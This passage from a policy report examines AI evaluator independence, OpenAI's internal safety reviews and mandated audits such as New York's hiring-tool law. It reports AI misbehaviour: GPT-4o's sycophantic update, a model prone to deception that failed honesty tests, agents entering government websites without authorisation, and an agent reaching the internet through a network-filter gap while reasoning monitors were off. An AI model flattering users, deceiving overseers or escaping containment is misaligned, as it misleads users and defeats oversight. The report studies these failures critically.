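METR seems willing to publish criticism of Anthropic, which gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR assessed the equivalent section of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published this review two weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been expensive.

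On the same day, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reported that the study had raised concern among researchers about how close the leading companies were to AI that improves itself, and some researchers called for new regulation. A client who wanted reassurance would not have welcomed either report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, and it described the important evidence that it could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Competition is a plausible reason for the redactions, but a sceptical reader still cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

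In an earlier review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the part of the August report on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Anthropic removed a great deal later, once METR had seen more of its confidential information. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but it can leave the public with less of the evidence.

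A few critical reports cannot rule out leniency, since Gujarat's auditors were badly biased and still reported some violations. Measuring METR's leniency would require knowing what it saw and chose to leave out. For Transluce, the committee of OpenAI's board will be able to check part of this by comparing the full findings with the public report. Back-checks by a second team with the same access would be a stronger test, but nobody has arranged any.

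The prediction that evaluators flatter their clients has so far found little support in METR's verdicts, but more in the work around them, such as choosing questions and drafting reports. OpenAI helped to choose the questions in the Hugging Face inquiry and ruled out several that could have embarrassed it, and METR admits that concern for future cooperation affected its drafting. These effects are hard to separate from those of METR's lack of legal powers. A public investigator with a warrant could have asked about the safeguards without OpenAI's agreement, and would not have needed to worry about being invited to the next inquiry.

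### Shared donors and former colleagues

Some critics distrust these evaluators for other reasons, such as where their staff used to work and who funds them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. The forum had published an open letter on the conditions for embedded evaluation that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman replied that many of the forum's own members don't fit that description. They have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has spent heavily on AI risk. Some of the billionaires behind the movement's charities also invest in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people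 would react if evaluators of BP and Shell had similar ties to those companies.

Evaluators do have ties to AI companies, and these raise a fair question about public trust. But the ties alone don't show that any finding was wrong. The field is so small that nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model has worked with or for someone who builds one, so a strict rule against such ties might leave few people able to do the work.

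The forum's own standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for gaps in the standard.

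The clearest gap concerns employment. AEF-1's checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or have an offer pending. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of METR's team on the November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist entry that nobody worked for both was still correct. Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosure, so readers could learn of the conflict too, but AEF-1 did not require METR to take the person off the project.

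AEF-1's rule against control covers only the developer under evaluation, so it would allow a competitor to control the evaluator, although AEF-1 would require disclosure of any shares the competitor held. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic directs Goodfire's work, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot address evaluators' hope of future access.

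Only the last of these objections concerns client satisfaction, and the different sources of bias should lead to different mistakes. An evaluator that wants a company to invite it back has a reason to go easy on that company's models, but not on a model that anyone can download. A donor with shares in Anthropic might want an evaluator to treat Anthropic favorably even if Anthropic never gives it access, and might not mind if it criticizes OpenAI harshly. An employee hoping for a job at an AI company has a personal reason to be agreeable that colleagues on the same project do not share.

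Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could push evaluators the other way, because they have reason to welcome frightening results. Their money may also draw researchers towards studying rogue agents and away from more ordinary harms. METR's warnings about Anthropic are evidence that it wasn't trying to please the company or its shareholders, but not that it was free of donor bias, since an evaluator that wanted to please worried donors might have written the same thing.

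The remedies differ too. A waiting period before staff can join a company they have evaluated would deal with job offers, and wider disclosure would help with donors. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors already cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. None of these measures affects a developer's power to refuse access for the next evaluation. A law could limit that power, or the developer could give up some of it by contract, for instance by granting three years of access and agreeing not to end it over anything the evaluator publishes. The evaluator would then have little to fear in the first two years, but the pressure would return as the contract neared its end.

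## Safety testing inside OpenAI

A company's own safety staff do not have to worry about being invited back. They can use its unreleased models every day, and they usually know far more about them than METR or AISI can learn in a few weeks. But they work for the business that wants to sell those models, and their managers can overrule them.

OpenAI's record is the best documented, largely because the company has publicly explained several of its mistakes. Other developers do not necessarily do better. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems without permission.

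OpenAI does not appear to have published how it appraises or rewards its testers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial measure governs their work. There is better evidence on how much the testers' judgement counted when it conflicted with other measures.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-4o. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model over 24 and 25 April. The new version praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it can arise when a model learns to exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of learning to give better answers.

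OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed training that had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, also described the tests before the launch, some testers' doubts and the decision to go ahead.

The problem began in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

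An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's overall lead is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

This is positive only when w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone raises w to only 0.35. The frank answer stays ahead, and testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Both changes together raise w to 0.5, and the model learns to flatter.

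OpenAI then put the finished update through its usual checks.

| Check before launch | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them measured sycophancy specifically |
| Safety tests | OpenAI reported no failure | They dealt mostly with malicious users seeking dangerous help |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |
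| Live comparison with a small group of users | They seemed to like the new version | This was the evidence in favour of launching |

The company also tested for deception and invented facts. It used these tests mainly to track progress over time, so a poor result would not normally have blocked a release.

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had misgivings they could not quantify. They launched it, in the company's words, "due to the positive signals from the users". By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

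### What the explanations establish

OpenAI's second account is unusually direct evidence, because the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overridden its own experts. It shows that users' approval outweighed a professional warning, and that OpenAI regards this as a mistake. It also shows that users' approval had helped cause the problem, since OpenAI had used thumbs-up data in training. The live comparison then judged the model on the same kind of data, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well.

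The users were rating the model, and the account does not establish that anyone judged the testers by client satisfaction. No tester stood to lose anything if a user rated the model poorly. As far as anyone can tell, the testers did not soften their findings either. They said that something was off, and their managers gave more weight to the user ratings. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors themselves reported what factory owners wanted to hear.

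OpenAI's mistake is closer to what Bevan and Hood called synecdoche than to decoupling. In synecdoche, managers let something they can measure stand for everything they care about. Decoupling would mean that OpenAI ran hands-on tests for show. The tests did not affect the outcome, but by its own account the company considered the warning and weighed it wrongly.

The managers have a reasonable defence, because the warning was vague and a company that held back every update that some tester found slightly odd might never release one. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which weakens that defence. It was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not turned any of this research into a test that models had to pass before release. Such a test might have given the experts a measurement to support their unease.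 OpenAI has not explained why it had no such test, and a shortage of staff or an oversight could explain it as well as commercial pressure could.

Live comparisons can also miss rare but serious harms, even if every user is a good judge of the answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users approve of 76 per cent of conversations with the old version. They approve of 80 per cent of ordinary conversations with the new version, but it does serious harm in one conversation in a thousand. Even if every harmed user pressed thumbs-down, approval would fall only from 80 to 79.92 per cent, still well above the old version's 76. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation with the new version, half a million conversations would do serious harm. OpenAI conceded that its comparisons lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

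### Targets for daily users

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the live comparison had been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, and that this had counted in the update's favour. This is consistent with OpenAI's own description, which lists usage patterns among the things its live comparisons measure. The newspaper also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had told staff that the company faced intense competition and one of its goals was to raise the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

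This is a commercial target, but it came six months after the GPT-4o update and cannot have caused it. It applied to the product, and nothing in the reporting shows that safety testers had to meet it or that their pay depended on it. The reporting does show that product managers still had a strong reason to favour whatever brought people back, months after OpenAI had admitted to giving users' approval too much weight. A rival's success apparently led managers to set the target, which then gave staff a reason to worry about features that made ChatGPT less engaging, so the two explanations are hard to separate here.

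OpenAI's two sets of promised reforms deal with this pressure differently. In its first explanation, the company proposed giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead of their immediate reactions. That would probably help, because some people tire of flattery. But someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

OpenAI made a stronger promise in its second explanation. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and live comparisons looked good. If it keeps this promise, an expert's doubts can stop a model that users like. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations.

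### From months of testing to days

In the same month as the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its most capable models from months to days. GPT-4, released in 2023, was evaluated for about six months, and one tester said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

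The reply is plausible but incomplete. A computer can put ten thousand prepared questions to a model overnight, and having a person spend a month on the same task would not make anyone safer. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of how much testing a model received.

But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. GPT-4o did well on its prepared tests, but the people who noticed a problem had spent time talking to the model. Staff need days or weeks to become familiar with a new model, follow up odd answers and design tests for behaviour nobody expected. If OpenAI automated the prepared tests and also cut this exploratory work, staff could have completed more tests while becoming less likely to find a new kind of danger. That would be output distortion, which the model of divided effort predicts when an employer rewards only the part of a job it can count.

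No published evidence shows that OpenAI rewarded its testers for speed or set them a quota. A launch date can shorten testing without either, and the Financial Times attributed OpenAI's timetable to competition. The shorter tests are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI judged its testers by throughput, and better evidence for the main rival explanation, competitive pressure.

OpenAI's experts noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, and managers had their warning before the launch, so lack of time does not explain what went wrong very well. Another month might have helped the testers identify the problem, but the company did not list haste among its reasons for missing it.

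### Have the tests grown longer since?

In April 2026, OpenAI was still launching models before outsiders had finished checking them. It released GPT-5.5 although AISI had not verified the final safeguards. There are signs of a slower pace from August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which describes an OpenAI publication from that November, reports that stronger requirements for evidence now slow the company's releases.

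Slower releases do not necessarily mean longer tests. OpenAI spent some of the delay repairing the systems that keep models off the internet, and for some of it paused work altogether. It gave no figure for testing time comparable to the six months for GPT-4 or the few days reported in 2025. As with the government institutes, the useful figure would be the number of working days testers had with each model, but for OpenAI it should also include the share of that time spent on open-ended testing. Without it, the claim that testing has recovered depends on OpenAI's word, as did the claim that automation had made up for the lost time.

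The clearest sign of change came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against its unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones, and *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it failed tests of honesty.

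As of April 2025, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. Seventeen months later, poor results on deception helped to stop a launch, as the company had promised after GPT-4o. This is good evidence that at least one of its tests affects decisions.

OpenAI may have given up less by the cancellation than it seems, because by 18 November it had already published risk ratings for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It also had strong reasons to look careful that week. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A better test of the reform would be a model with poor results on honesty and excellent ratings from users, due for release in a month without such events, just as a competitor launched something better.

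### Two pauses

OpenAI also stopped some of its development work twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks and became public on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its concern to the July attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" abilities in cyber attacks. "Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy for dangerous abilities.

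Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. The written rule seems to have had an effect. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the framework contained no specific safeguards for a model with Critical abilities. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but it had not updated the document since April 2025. The company therefore had no agreed standard for resuming development when it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, under safeguards that the critics say it improvised.

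The second pause began with a training task in which an AI agent was meant to search a stored copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked the repair and attacked the system again to test it. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the July attack were not enough. Work resumed on 1 October.

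This second episode is the best available evidence on OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Because OpenAI had stated it in advance, staff could see that the argument for continuing had failed, and OpenAI stopped the run. If the safety case had existed only to reassure people, OpenAI would have changed some of the wording and continued.

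The pauses are also evidence against the idea that competition always overrides safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need for such a pause, because it believed its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. OpenAI therefore gave up time that its closest rival did not. But the two pauses totalled under a month, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Pauses this short are compatible with a race in which both companies slow down briefly after something alarming.

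### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out controls for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train in isolated systems without live internet access, and OpenAI has other models try to break out of those systems. Before employees use a model more widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before release, it runs further tests, reviews alerts from internal use and brings in outside testers.

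Some of these controls leave little room for commercial pressure. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A tool called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being instructed to, and if the tool itself fails, output from the most advanced research models also stops. Managers don't have to choose between a safety warning and a launch date when the warning arrives, but they still decide what the monitors look for and when work resumes.

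The reviews between stages depend more on judgement. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the nonprofit's board oversees their decisions. OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework before *Managing frontier AI risk* came out, so the procedure may since have changed.

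In that arrangement, as in the GPT-4o decision, experts give their opinion and executives who are also responsible for the business can set it aside. The added paperwork may still help, because an executive who overrules a written recommendation leaves a record that the board committee can read, whereas a tester's feeling that a chatbot is slightly off is easy to forget. But staff who must pass a review to reach the next stage also have a reason to write reports that will pass, which is the effect Power described in audited organisations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A weak argument in an impressive format could give leaders more confidence than the evidence justifies.

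The board's Safety and Security Committee is the main protection against this. It can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, in decisions on safety and security, the company's directors would consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Few of the evaluators in other industries have had such explicit protection from commercial measures.

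Not For Private Gain doubts that the defence is as strong as it looks. The committee's members are part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own. When the group wrote in September, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and two directors who joined that year run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. OpenAI has not published how it defines a decision on "safety and security". The definition matters because the company said in 2025 that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. Under a narrow definition, an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users would be a product decision, and the directors could take revenue and daily users into account.

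OpenAI has a second, narrower policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and Europe. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but only some risks from those it uses internally. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the framework omits the commitment to stop development at Critical levels. OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the framework, so it could abandon the stricter promises left out of it with less risk of a penalty.

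OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many models its reviewers sent back, what changed before those models passed, and how often leaders rejected the advisory group's recommendation. If a review process has never delayed a model, the models may all have been excellent, or the process may be a formality. Kolter's two formal delays and the cancelled October launch make it less likely that OpenAI's reviews are a formality, but nobody outside the company knows how many reviews there were in total.

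### The July incident and the schedule

Not For Private Gain's highly critical account of the attack on Hugging Face includes several decisions that could be explained by OpenAI's timetable having made its testing careless. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

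OpenAI's failure to understand what it was seeing is a better-documented explanation than schedule pressure. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not grasp what this meant. The critics do not cite any schedule, target or launch date as a cause, and METR's inquiry, which had a narrow remit, did not document one. Schedule pressure may have contributed to the quick restart in July, but establishing that would require internal messages or testimony about why staff wanted the tests running again.

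Jackson gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies to good decisions as much as bad ones. OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025 and listened to them in September 2026, and each time it could lawfully have done the opposite.

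## AI auditors required by law, from New York's hiring rules to frontier developers

One answer to Jackson's objection is to require outside audits by law. Illinois passed such a law for frontier developers in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires the largest of them to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, so the first results are more than a year away. Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of the AI software that employers use to sort job applicants. Researchers have studied that law closely, and most of their findings are discouraging.

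### What New York asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors are not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they are employed by or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor that sold it. Being paid for the audit does not disqualify them. Under this auditee-pays model, employers hire and pay the auditors themselves or rely on an audit that the vendor has arranged.

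The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that decides who goes forward, the auditor calculates

selection rate = applicants in a group who advance / all applicants in that group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men apply and 100 advance, while 100 women apply and 45 advance. The selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

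Many tools give applicants a score instead of a decision. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide large differences among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But the employer may interview only the 20 highest scorers, and if those are 15 men and 5 women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. A correctly conducted audit would not reveal this difference.

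### A search for missing audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for the audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

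The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software but have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

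Some employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiff. Several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the study began, and did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked why.

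Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line. The gap resembles the one in Gujarat, where auditors reported far less pollution than the back-checks found, but in New York it could have arisen even with honest auditors, if employers were less likely to publish bad results. Suppose auditors correctly report a low ratio at 60 of 100 employers, and employers publish one in ten of the bad results and half of the good ones. The public would see six bad audits and 20 good ones, so low ratios would appear in 23 per cent of published audits, compared with 60 per cent of all audits.

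### What the auditors sell

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the audit, some advised on how to fix what it found, and a few certified that someone else had audited properly. Two said that general advice on responsible AI paid better than helping with audits.

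Many auditors had audited companies they already worked with. American law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit, but New York has no similar ban for auditors of hiring tools. An auditor who hopes to sell a client a training course or a software subscription risks losing that sale as well as the audit fee if the two quarrel. Such an auditor could also gain from reporting a bad result, since it gives the client a reason to buy advice on improving it. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients had made the audits better, because the clients learned to keep better data.

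The auditors' main practical complaint was a lack of data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the data and may refuse to share it. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity. One with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. An audit can therefore be poor because the auditor had too little data, regardless of who paid for it.

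The interviews are better evidence that auditors could be lenient than that they were. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that their own firm never would. No professional body or regulator was in a position to check. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and the auditors with the most to hide may well have been among those who declined.

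### Random scores and unknown applicants

The best evidence on the quality of the audits comes from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 auditors.

Some of these audits could not have revealed bias in the tool. The rules allow auditors to use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for meaningful statistics, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between groups, even if the tool is biased, because the tool did not produce them. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

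Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If s members of a group advanced out of n who applied, and another x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

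In the earlier example, 45 of 100 women advanced and the ratio was 0.9. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's rate would fall to 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio to 0.6. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to nearly 1.3. Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, that figure would drop to 28 per cent.

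These defects are serious, but they don't establish that auditors were protecting their clients. Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so auditors did put unwelcome numbers into reports that the public could read. This is consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low.

One auditor went further than the law required and declared whether each tool had "passed". Some tools passed even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Either the auditor was lenient or its clients withheld the failed audits, and finding out which would require seeing the unpublished reports.

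If the prediction about limits holds here, the 0.8 line should also produce a threshold effect, with a cluster of ratios between, say, 0.80 and 0.82 and a gap just below. A large share of ratios above 0.8 is not enough to show this effect. Gerchick and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check for it.

Competition on price may have done as much damage as flattery. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests. Automating the arithmetic is sensible, because a computer can divide one rate by another for almost nothing. But a person has to ask where the data came from and why half of it is missing, and an auditor competing on price would be tempted to cut that work. Testing this explanation would require figures on fees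 and hours like those Duflo and colleagues collected in Gujarat.

### Who was checking?

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The department had identified one problem when it looked at the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

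This back-check of the regulator compared two readings of the same documents, so it shows that the department missed problems but not whether the auditors' figures were right. The 17 problems were potential violations, and employers rather than auditors may have caused many of them, for example by leaving something out of the summary they posted.

Weak enforcement explains why employers could skip an audit or hide one, but not why an auditor would test a hiring tool with random numbers, although a regulator that read the reports carefully might have stopped this. The department's weakness is also hard to blame on commercial measures, because employers do not pay or choose the department. According to Wright and colleagues, it depended on complaints and had no power to look for violations itself, and applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists.

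The law also does not require anyone to act on an audit. Such decoupling of audits from decisions usually develops quietly, but in New York the statute itself allows it. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews as *Auditing Work*, recommends serious penalties and powers to inspect companies, since a firm may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. It also credits the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to take more care with AI generally, though these gains, while real, are modest for an audit law.

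### The accountants arrive

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to much richer companies. It makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year, covering matters such as illegal content and risks to elections. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), writing in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* before the first audits appeared, expected the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to take much of the work and turn it into a routine service.

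The rules bar auditors from accepting a fee that depends on the result or selling the platform certain related services, and require them to attach their contract to the report. But a late addition to the text confirms that a firm can audit both a platform's accounts and its compliance with the Act. Terzis and colleagues ask whether PwC or EY would hesitate to criticise a company like Google or Meta if they also wanted its accounting work.

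The platform also proposes the benchmarks for its own audit. If the auditor has reservations about them, the rules steer it towards an opinion of "positive with comments". An auditor could therefore follow every rule while measuring a platform against a standard it was already sure to meet. The rules also let auditors leave out anything they were unable to audit, if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will use this exemption to avoid the hardest questions, such as a recommendation system's effect on public debate, because accountants prefer methods they can repeat from one client to the next.

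The first reports came out in late 2024 and, largely as predicted, Big Four firms wrote most of them. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Among the exceptions, X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a start-up that was also one of the busiest auditors of New York's hiring tools. Auditors reported breaches at several platforms, so they were not approving everything, but this doesn't show whether they missed or softened others. Comparing their findings with those of the European Commission, which investigates some of the same platforms under the same Act, would be a reasonable substitute for back-checks.

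Britain's Online Safety Act instead lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, choose a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or approve one that the platform suggests. When Ofcom chooses, the platform cannot pick a lenient auditor. Ofcom expects to use this power mainly in more serious cases, so it does not replace a yearly check.

### Britain's assurance industry

The British government sees AI auditing partly as an industry to encourage. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, describes about 524 firms, with more than 12,000 jobs and over £1 billion a year in economic value. "Assurance" here covers audits, tests, certificates, and related tools and advice.

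These figures measure the size of the industry. A firm that approved every system after an hour's work would raise all three. The roadmap recognises that customers struggle to tell good assurance from bad, and it proposes a code of ethics, a skills framework for the profession, guidance on what information assessors need to see, and an £11 million innovation fund. Better-trained people will probably do better audits, but training and codes are inputs to an audit and don't measure its quality. One measure of quality would be the share of approved systems in which a second, independent assessor found a serious fault.

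No individual auditor has to meet a growth target, so the figures give auditors little direct reason to be lenient. The risk is that a government department that has promised a thriving assurance industry may hesitate to publish back-checks that embarrass it, much as ministers who had promised shorter hospital waits were reluctant to investigate how trusts achieved them.

### Licensed verifiers for frontier developers

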